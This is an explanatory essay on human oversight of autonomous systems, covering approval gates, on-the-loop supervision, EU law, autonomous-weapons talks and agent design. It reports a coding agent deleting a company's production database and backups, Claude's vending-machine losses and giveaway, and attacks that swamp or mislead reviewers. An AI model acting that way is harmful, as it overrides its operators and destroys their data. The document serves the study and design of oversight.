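# Human oversight of autonomous decisions when many systems act at different speeds

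## Where a person can stand in a machine's decisions, and how much time each decision allows

Human oversight of autonomous systems means keeping people able to approve, stop or correct machines' decisions. Laws, military doctrine and commercial software often require it for high-impact actions, meaning actions that are hard to undo, do serious harm if wrong, or affect people outside the system. Oversight is a long-standing concern in aviation and the remote control of vehicles, and the concern has since spread to weapons, power grids, financial markets, driverless taxis and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer. Oversight is difficult when a machine acts faster than a person can read, and harder still when one person is responsible for hundreds of machines or when the machines affect one another.

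LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, gives an example in which a user tells an agent to archive some old orders and then delete them. The agent reads the table of orders, which it may do without approval. It then proposes to write the old orders to a file and to run a database command that deletes every order from before 2025. The software pauses both steps, saves the agent's state, shows an engineer the exact command, and waits for her to approve or reject the deletion. The data are placeholders, but they suggest what a real reviewer would have to check, because the archive file holds only one order while the sample delete tool reports 42 rows deleted.

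### One agent, three places for a person

The point where the agent stops is called an approval gate, and the engineer is a human in the loop, meaning someone who must approve an action before the system can take it. Developers choose which actions get a gate. LangChain's sample settings for production databases require a manager's approval to delete records but no approval to read the database's structure. Developers can also write a rule that checks each command and pauses everything except read-only queries.

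With a human on the loop, the same agent deletes the old orders by itself while the engineer watches a live log and can halt the deletion if she sees something wrong. In a more cautious version, the agent announces the deletion and goes ahead ten minutes later unless she objects.

A human over the loop sets limits in advance and does not follow the deletion itself. Earlier in the year, she allowed the agent to delete only orders more than seven years old, no more than a thousand a day, and only after a backup has succeeded. The database enforces these limits. Once a month, she reads a summary of what the agent did and tightens or loosens the limits.

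Usage varies between fields. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes humans as in, on or out of the loop. "Out of the loop" covers cases where an agent acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. A person over the loop is more involved, because she later reviews the results and revises the limits.

### Levels, gates and switches

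Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels, from human control to full automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the scale in 2000. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4, it lists the options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward, it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10, it ignores the person altogether. The LangChain gate is at level 5 and the ten-minute notice is at level 6.

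Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both, and rejects the implication of a single scale that people lose control as automation grows. For instance, a database that restores any deleted row with one click gives the engineer more control without making the agent less automatic.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) criticize the scale for a different reason. It treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, although the person's role changes in kind there. At level 5, nothing happens without her, so her act is constitutive of the decision and she is a gate. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless she prevents it, so her act can only be corrective and she is a switch. Baum and Laux distinguish the two roles by asking what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the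 loop if no decision can take effect, and on the loop if a decision takes effect anyway but she could have prevented, changed or overridden it. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become.

This test depends on how the software behaves, whatever buttons it displays. LangChain warns developers that the rule for deciding whether a command needs approval runs a second time when the agent resumes. If the second check shows that no approval was necessary, the software ignores the engineer's answer and runs the command even if she rejected it, so she can neither hold it back nor stop it.

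Baum and Laux also divide corrective roles by timing. Real-time oversight can stop the decision at hand, while delayed oversight, such as a weekly audit, can change only later decisions. In advance oversight, a person sets the boundaries before the system runs and revises them based on what it did. A human over the loop combines advance and delayed oversight. Oversight counts as real-time however long the delay, provided the reviewer can still stop the decision, as when a batch of decisions sits overnight and a reviewer can stop each one in the morning.

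One person can have several of these roles with the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She can influence emergency braking only if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Calling a whole car or agent "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative, because the label applies to a particular decision.

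Baum and Laux conclude from this that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, calls for a switch, meaning someone prepared to monitor and in a position to intervene. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is a gate but is not overseeing the system. They argue that a capable switch may protect people better than such a gate. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and it leaves open how attentive gates compare with attentive switches.

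### How much time a decision leaves

Whether a person can do anything useful from her position depends on how much time the decision allows. A system's time-scale is the typical time between its decisions. The decision window runs from when a system proposes an action until it is too late for the action to be useful or for anyone to stop it. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Decision | Time-scale | Decision window | Where a person can act |
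|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading order | Microseconds to milliseconds | About the same, because the price moves on | Over the loop |
| Grid protection: disconnecting a faulty line | Constant checks, but perhaps months between disconnections | About a tenth of a second | Over the loop |
| Last-moment collision avoidance | Many checks a second | A second or a few | Mostly over the loop |
| Robotaxi's question to a remote helper | Occasional, though the car steers many times a second | Seconds to minutes, if the car can wait | In the loop for that question |
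| Coding agent's command | Seconds to minutes | Seconds if it runs at once, days if the agent can pause | In, on or over the loop |
| Annual policy review | A year | Weeks to months | In the loop |

How often a system acts does not determine its decision window, the time a person has to intervene. The device that protects a power line may disconnect it only once in several months, but when a fault occurs there is no time to ask anyone. A coding agent issues commands all day, yet its developers can make the window as long as they like. LangChain's *SQL agent*, a tutorial for building a database agent, explains that a developer can pause a run indefinitely before a query, as long as the storage holding its saved state survives.

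Hobbs and Li match positions to time in much the same way. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits cases where human decisions may come too slowly, and full independence suits a craft that cannot stay in regular contact with an operator. In one of their examples, the F-16 fighter, the usual roles are reversed. The pilot flies while an automatic system monitors for an impending crash into the ground. When it predicts one, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Pilots dislike needless interventions, so the designers made the system wait until after a human pilot would have manoeuvred. By then there is no time to ask for approval, so the system switches control itself. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since it entered service in 2014.

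For a person to affect a decision, the waiting time plus the review time must fit inside the decision window:

w + r ≤ d

Here w is the time before she starts to look at the proposal, r is the time she needs to judge it, and d is the decision window. Suppose the agent proposes its deletion at six in the evening. The engineer opens the request at nine the next morning and spends five minutes comparing the command with the archive file. For a yearly clear-out, the fifteen-hour wait does no harm. If the same command is meant to free space on a disk that will fill up at midnight, her approval comes nine hours late. The action alone therefore does not determine d. The wait w also grows with the number of requests ahead in the queue, which matters a great deal once one person oversees many systems.

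If a person in the loop answers late, a useful action comes too late or never happens, whereas a late reaction from a person on the loop lets a harmful action go through. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a harmful action from 2026. Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental software startup PocketOS, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to its cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company eventually recovered its data. Somebody watching a log would have had at most nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it, and might have had no way to stop a single call partway through.

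Designers therefore have to choose a safe fallback for when no human answers in time. A robotaxi can pull over, and an agent can postpone a deletion. An aircraft heading for a hillside has no such fallback because continuing is the dangerous option, so a person has to set its limits beforehand. A single system can use preset limits for its fast decisions and refer its slow ones to people.

### Present without being in control

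A person can satisfy the time condition and still change nothing, because a one-second glance fits inside almost any window long enough for a person to use. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. Even on her first request of the day, an engineer may see that the archive holds one order and the deletion covers 42, but approve anyway because the agent is usually right. Another reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine approval requests. By the sixtieth request, the same engineer may have stopped opening the archive file.

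Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked conversations between an AI study assistant and 159 students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but no change to the screen removed their doubt about whether the work mattered. The group was small and came from one course, the tutors reviewed conversations afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, and the researchers studied the quality of the work rather than how many errors were missed. The study therefore provides some evidence that repetitive review bores people, but very little about how boredom affects their catch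 rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops.

Another difficulty is whether the person's judgment is independent of the system. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment by other means. A radiologist could have if she reads the scan herself as well as the software's marks on it. A clinician who has worked for years with a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate may have adopted its method of assessing risk, and she still uses that method even when she overrules the program. An engineer who reads only the agent's own summary of a command is also in a weak position because she cannot tell what the summary leaves out.

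These people lack what is usually called meaningful human control, in which a person has the information, time, authority and understanding to change the outcome. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaigning organisation Article 36 on British weapons. Within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments broadly like the idea but have never agreed on a definition.

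*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to give a philosophical account of such control. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. The paper extends this theory to people and machines acting together, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

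One of the conditions, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if either were different, the behaviour would be too. Their example is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake but was detecting snow in the background. The deletion command has the same weakness. The engineer wants to remove orders that nobody needs any more, but the command selects them by date, so it can delete an order from 2024 that a customer is disputing.

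The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have the understanding that tracing requires, but no one person has all of it, so nobody is in control.

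Neither condition requires an approval gate. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They think people can keep control at a distance in space and time. But they judged that the robots of 2018 failed the tracking condition on an open battlefield, and they doubted that commanders understood the machines well enough to meet the tracing condition just by following existing targeting procedures. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage, is guilty because she has meaningful control of it.

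## The case for human approval of every high-impact action

Supporters of approval gates want a person to approve every high-impact action before it happens, because a later check may come after the harm is done. They accept that a person can click "approve" without being in control. Some of their arguments are about consequences, so evidence about how well reviewers perform could strengthen or weaken them. Others are about who has the right to decide, and would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

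### Why a person should agree first

Some harms are permanent. PocketOS eventually got its deleted data back, but nobody can restore a life, or the privacy of a medical record that strangers have copied. An audit comes too late for such actions, and a stop button helps only if somebody is watching at the right second. In rough terms, a gate pays for itself when

p × c × H > k

Here p is the chance that a proposed action is dangerous, c is the reviewer's catch rate, H is the cost of the harm, and k is the cost of one review, including the delay. Suppose one proposed deletion in a thousand is wrong, a wrong deletion costs $200,000, and the engineer stops only half of the wrong ones. Each review then saves $100 on average, which is probably more than five minutes of her time costs. A mediocre reviewer can therefore be worth having when H is large, but if a wrong deletion costs $200, each review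 saves only ten cents. The formula leaves out the useful actions she rejects by mistake. It also treats c as a constant, although approval fatigue is likely to lower it as requests multiply. This part of the case depends heavily on measured catch rates.

Requiring human approval also helps to settle who must answer for an action. An officer who approves a strike on a particular vehicle knows what she is agreeing to, and a court can ask her why she agreed. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may know much less. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) argued that the consequences of such weapons are unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and the timing of the attack. A similar concern underlies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which fails when nobody involved understands enough to be responsible. However, a hurried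 reviewer may take the blame for failures she had no real chance to prevent.

For decisions over life and rights, many supporters think human judgment is necessary regardless of its accuracy. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports a joint appeal in which the heads of the UN and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarizes an ICRC meeting on the subject and lists three main objections to these weapons: loss of human agency, loss of human dignity, and erosion of moral responsibility. On this view, a machine that kills the right person still wrongs him, because no human considered whether he should die. Someone whose loan application is refused by a bank's system without human review has a similar but weaker claim.

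Better technology does not resolve this objection, because somebody who holds the dignity view need not prefer whichever weapon kills fewer civilians, as somebody who cares only about the number of civilian deaths should. But the dignity view also requires the reviewer to consider each target, and an officer who approves a list of targets at one second each has hardly considered anybody. The view also gives little reason to require human approval for actions on databases.

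People may also know things that are missing from the system's data. For instance, the engineer may know that an order is disputed even though no table records the dispute. Pausing for approval can also stop an error from spreading. Suppose an agent misreads the date column, deletes the wrong orders, recalculates demand from the orders that remain, and then cancels deliveries from suppliers. A reviewer who catches the deletion prevents the later mistakes too.

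Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, combine several of these reasons in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how far the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's course. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides whether to take another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. After considering how each level affects values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, they conclude that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They consider the safety risks the most serious because they endanger lives. They support developing agents that leave some control with a person, but not those at the top level.

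One of their examples comes from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their stations before officers discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human checks when people have at least a few minutes and sources of information other than the faulty computer, as these officers did.

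Mitchell and her colleagues rely on earlier research and companies' descriptions of their products, and they report no experiment comparing agents with and without approval gates. Their argument is strongest against giving up control altogether. It doesn't by itself show that every high-impact action needs prior approval, because a person who watches and can intervene, or who sets firm limits in advance, also keeps some control. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, usually within limits that people have set, so it is harder to treat the top level as one that developers have yet to reach.

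### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions, but it rarely requires human approval beforehand. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore refuse a loan automatically and have an employee review the refusal only if the applicant complains.

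The word "solely" limits the article to decisions without real human involvement. European data protection authorities have said that a token reviewer does not count, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot easily avoid the rule by employing a clerk who follows the score.

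*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recruiting agent that screens applications, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails. The paper lists Article 22 of the GDPR among the rules that apply to this agent. The agent also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so Article 14 of that Act applies too.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Baum and Laux argue that these are mostly powers to intervene rather than to approve actions in advance. The article requires advance approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence,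 training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

These duties do not yet apply. In 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by area, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

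Even after those dates, many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system but are not necessarily high-risk, and they judge the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to run with little human involvement. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, a coding agent that deploys software is not high-risk by default, and neither is an accounting agent that triggers payments, unless it assesses creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore usually not apply to an agent that can erase a company's database, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, while the case for approval depends on what a particular action could do.

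### Weapons and the Geneva conference

US policy on autonomous weapons refers to human judgment rather than approval. The Department of Defense's directive on the subject, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army publication, treats the January 2023 version as current US policy. The directive does not cover autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

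The directive's definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), distinguish weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further input, and this category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised one to a human on the loop. The directive permits both, and Breaking Defense (2023) quotes an official as saying that it prohibits no particular weapon system. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but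 they approve a type of weapon, and the judgment about a particular attack may consist of deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 version.

Governments have been firmer about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American commitment is wider than that statement because it also covers actions that inform the decision, such as identifying an incoming missile. These are political statements that no inspector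 verifies, but they show that governments with much to gain from speed will accept a human approval step when a mistake could kill millions.

The ICRC wants binding law for conventional weapons too. In March, the ICRC (2026) described an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strictly restricting all others. If states adopted these rules, a person would have to select any human target. A system that shoots down missiles could still choose its own targets within limits on its area, duration and use.

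States considered such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ziegler (2026) reports that the United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one (*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The conference could decide only by consensus.

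According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the United States argued for a non-binding document on autonomous weapons, which states could apply at once without ratification and revise as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a draft treaty protocol within a year. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years, with ten days of meetings a year, to write a document. The group will report in 2028 and recommend whether the document should be binding.

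The chairman told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The experts must also work by consensus, so one government can still block a recommendation for binding rules.

The conference did endorse a set of points the experts had agreed on in September. 日本時事新聞 lists limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, a responsible human chain of command, an ability to stop the weapon where feasible, and precautions against automation bias. States also agreed that they cannot transfer responsibility for a weapon's use to a machine, but not that a person must approve each attack. Outside nuclear weapons and a few cases in European law, therefore, it is mostly up to organisations whether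 to require human approval of every high-impact action.

### How an approval gate works

Software developers have built many such gates for AI agents. A language model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces a request, which names a tool and gives the inputs for it, and ordinary software around the model carries the request out. The gate is a check in that software, between the request and the action:

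1. The software compares the request with a list of rules. If a rule calls for approval, the software does not run the tool.
2. It saves the agent's state, including the conversation so far, the results of earlier steps and the pending request.
3. It shows the reviewer the tool's name and the exact inputs. A good display adds what she needs in order to judge them, such as the number of rows that the command would delete.
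4. She approves, rejects or edits the request. She might add a condition that spares disputed orders.
5. The software records her decision, loads the saved state and continues. It runs the original or the edited command, or tells the model that she rejected the request, so that the model can propose something else.

The Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on managing agents, found similar designs across the industry (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Amazon's version distinguishes a simple confirmation from a "return of control", which lets the person change the inputs or add missing context. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

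Letting reviewers edit commands makes the approval gate more useful, because they can correct a nearly right command instead of sending it back. It also creates a small risk, because later steps may proceed as though the original command had run if the software does not pass the edit to the model.

The display also affects security. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate attacks on the reviewer, which could wear her out with floods of requests or exploit automation bias with harmless-looking summaries. Showing her the literal command helps against misleading summaries if she can read it.

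A gate also has to cover every route to the action. If the agent needs approval to use the delete tool but can freely run scripts, it can delete the same rows with a script. It is safer to deny the agent's own account permission to delete and let only the software behind the gate use an account that has it. Nannini and colleagues likewise treat restricting an agent's privileges, by means outside the model, as a central problem of compliance.

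### Reducing the delay

The obvious objection to requiring approval is that it takes time. If an agent takes 200 actions a day, one after another, and each waits ten minutes for approval, the waiting alone comes to more than 33 hours. Bengio and colleagues accept in their tenth principle, on human oversight, that people cannot approve each action as chains of actions grow longer. They would place human decisions at points that depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If only three of the 200 actions need approval, the wait falls to half an hour.

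Supporters of human approval cite Singapore's framework for agents, which names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. If an agent that normally deletes forty rows proposed to delete forty thousand, that would be unusual even if a backup made the deletion reversible. The database's owner might also forbid any change to the payroll table without her consent.

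An action's reversibility does not determine its risk. An agent cannot take back a message to a colleague about lunch, but no one needs to approve it. It can reverse a 50 per cent price cut the next day, but only after a day of losses. Designers can also make some actions more reversible. If the database keeps deleted rows for thirty days, an ordinary deletion may no longer need human approval, though permanently erasing the stored rows would. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse each bundle as a unit. Such measures work only within the organisation's own systems, so they cannot retrieve a file that an outsider has already downloaded.

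They also suggest relaxing approval once an agent has proved reliable, but proving this for rare and serious actions takes a long time. If an agent completes n independent actions without a dangerous one, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous actions is about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one action in a thousand is dangerous therefore takes about 3,000 safe actions in a row. At three high-impact actions a day, that is almost three years, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. A good record on routine actions accumulates faster but is weaker evidence about the actions that most need approval.

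Another way to limit the delay is to hold up only the work that depends on the pending action. Nannini and colleagues describe how an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and determines their order. Often some of these tasks do not need one another's results. If a hold lasts h, and the held action could slip by s without delaying the end of the whole job, the delay to the job is

max(0, h − s)

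Suppose the agent needs ten minutes to archive the old orders, one minute to delete them and twenty to rebuild the index. Meanwhile, it compiles a sales report from a separate ledger, which takes three hours. The deletion can be postponed by up to 149 minutes without delaying the whole job. A two-hour wait for approval would therefore cause no delay, whereas pausing the entire agent for that time would delay the job by two hours. An overnight wait of fifteen hours would delay the job by about twelve and a half hours, although the report would be ready on time.

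This works only if the branches are independent. If the report had used the orders table, its figures might have depended on whether the agent read the table before or after the engineer approved the deletion. Other work can also change the data while the request waits. The engineer may approve the deletion of 42 orders when the same command would by then delete 45. Just before it acts, the software should therefore check that the facts she relied on still hold, and ask again if they do not.

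Branches can also go wrong for the same reason even when they share no data. If the deletion is wrong because the agent misread the date format, the report may contain the same mistake. Letting the report continue therefore weakens the protection against spreading errors that made the pause attractive. A reasonable compromise is to continue work that stays inside the system, such as drafting the report, and hold anything that would send results to other people.

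### Who decides which actions need approval

If risk determines which actions need approval, much of the responsibility moves from the reviewer to whoever writes the rules. Bengio and colleagues divide the work between developers, who build the means for an agent to pause, and the organisations that use agents, which set rules to suit their own circumstances. This makes sense to the extent that an organisation knows what its database contains. But the organisation is also slowed by every delay, while customers or strangers may be harmed if it sets the threshold for approval too high.

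Nannini and colleagues say that a provider should start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. An inventory at least gives an auditor something to check. It is easiest to write for narrow tools such as "issue refund". A tool that runs any command on a computer can list a folder or erase a disk, so its name is little guide to its risk. Approval rules then have to cover individual commands, and if they miss an unfamiliar way of deleting data, the deletion goes through with no human involved.

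Developers can require approval for everything except a short list of actions they know are safe, but the system then tends to ask too often, which brings back the delay and the fatigue. Developers can also have a program estimate the risk of each action, but then a machine decides which decisions people see. In either case, a promise that people approve every high-impact action means in practice that they approve every action that somebody's rules identify as high-impact. The promise is worth most where such actions are few and easy to recognise, as with launching a nuclear weapon or dropping a production database.

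### Harmless steps that add up

Some harms come from many small actions rather than a single high-impact one. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Requiring approval for expensive gifts might have prevented the PlayStation giveaway, but no sensible rule would have required a manager to approve each discounted cube, even though the discounts together turned a profit into a loss. The sums were small, but an agent that buys parts for a factory could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

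A running total helps when the harms simply add up. If payments over $500 need approval, an agent can make twenty payments of $490 to the same supplier, totaling $9,800, without anyone seeing them. A rule that counts everything paid to that supplier since the last review would stop the agent at the second payment. Somebody must still choose what to count and over what period.

Totals do not help when the danger comes from a combination of actions. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder for a colleague, then make the folder public an hour later so that a supplier can download a price list. Each step is ordinary and easy to reverse, but together they publish the customers' details. A reviewer has to see both steps together to catch this. Bengio and colleagues list reviewing whole plans as a form of oversight, and they cite a proposal by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit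 organisation, to check sequences of steps as well as single actions.

Plans take longer to read than single commands, and an agent may change its plan as results come in. The original approval then covers steps the agent has dropped but not the ones that replaced them. The reviewer can ask to see every revision, but that means more requests to review. If one agent copies a private list into a folder and another opens that folder to outsiders, neither agent's plan contains the leak.

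## The case for letting systems act while people watch and intervene

Supporters of keeping a human on the loop object to the delay and fatigue that approval gates cause. People have limited attention, and most of a machine's decisions don't need it. Supporters would rather let the system act, show a person its overall activity, and let her step in when something looks wrong. She might then notice a run of small discounts that no single approval request would reveal.

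Suppose a coding agent takes 400 actions a day and an engineer has 200 minutes to oversee it. If she approves every action, she has thirty seconds for each. If software picks out the ten most unusual, she has twenty minutes for each, long enough to open the archive file and count the orders. Checking only those ten works better as long as the dangerous action is usually among them.

Many people already work like this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, McCain, Millar and colleagues (2026) sampled almost a million actions by agents that customers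 had built on the company's models, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude rated the actions, and the researchers could not always tell real actions from tests. If the estimate is roughly right and people had to approve every action, more than 99 per cent of their reviews would be of actions that could be undone.

### Designing supervision by exception

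A log of every command is a poor display for a supervisor, because she has to read all of it to find the line that matters. She needs to see the agent's goal, its progress, running totals such as rows deleted or money spent, and the raw data behind any warning. She also needs to be able to stop one task without stopping everything else, or she will hesitate to stop anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty agents, found that most let the user stop them, but some lacked such fine-grained controls. Two agents that operate a web browser, Perplexity's Comet and one from the company Browser Use, gave users no way to intervene once a task had started.

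An engineer who isn't reading everything needs to be alerted when something requires her attention. The agent can ask her when it is unsure, or separate software can raise an alert when a total leaves its usual range. With either method, false alarms are a problem when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the alert fires for 90 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so about eleven alerts in twelve are false, and an engineer used to dismissing false alerts may well dismiss a real one.

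*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a user's past answers how often to check in. In a test, one simulated user approved 95 per cent of proposals, and the agent stopped pausing for that user's approval of low-risk plans. It still paused for plans that touched security-sensitive code. That exception is important because a bored reviewer could approve 95 per cent of proposals even if the agent were unreliable.

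The handover to a person takes time, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring it in stages. Testers would record whether alerts fire at the right moments, how soon the person acknowledges them, and how much longer she needs before she is in competent control. They would also record what information reaches her and what the system does in the meantime. An intervention succeeds only if

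a + w + r + s ≤ d

This adds two delays to the earlier condition for a timely review. The alert takes time a to fire, and the stop command takes time s to work. As before, w is the wait, r the review time and d the decision window. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting a thousand rows a minute. The alert fires after one minute, the engineer opens it a minute later, and she needs four more minutes to see what is wrong. The agent deletes 6,000 rows if it keeps running until then, but 1,000 if it pauses when the alert fires.

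If nobody answers at all, the system can act, as with a veto, or hold, as with a gate. Let p and H again be the chance and the cost of harm, and B the benefit of a good action taken on time. Acting is the better default when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, or

p < B / (B + H)

If restarting a stalled web server saves $1,000 in sales and a mistaken restart costs $4,000, the system should restart it unless the chance of a mistake is above 20 per cent. Deleting old orders a day sooner may be worth $10, while a wrong deletion costs $200,000, so the system should wait for approval unless fewer than about one deletion in 20,000 is wrong. The same system can therefore restart servers unless a person stops it, but need a person's approval to delete orders.

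### How a robotaxi asks for help

Driverless vehicles apply this design on public roads. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles from a distance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks treat a remote specialist's answer as a suggestion. If no answer comes, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to Markey describes the exchange between car and helper in more detail:

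1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a specific question, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the question to a free helper who has the training for that kind of request.
3. The car stays in charge of the driving while it waits. It resolves the vast majority of questions itself before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise the helper answers or suggests a path, on average within seconds of the request.
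5. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one case it put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. If the car cannot keep a stable connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over.

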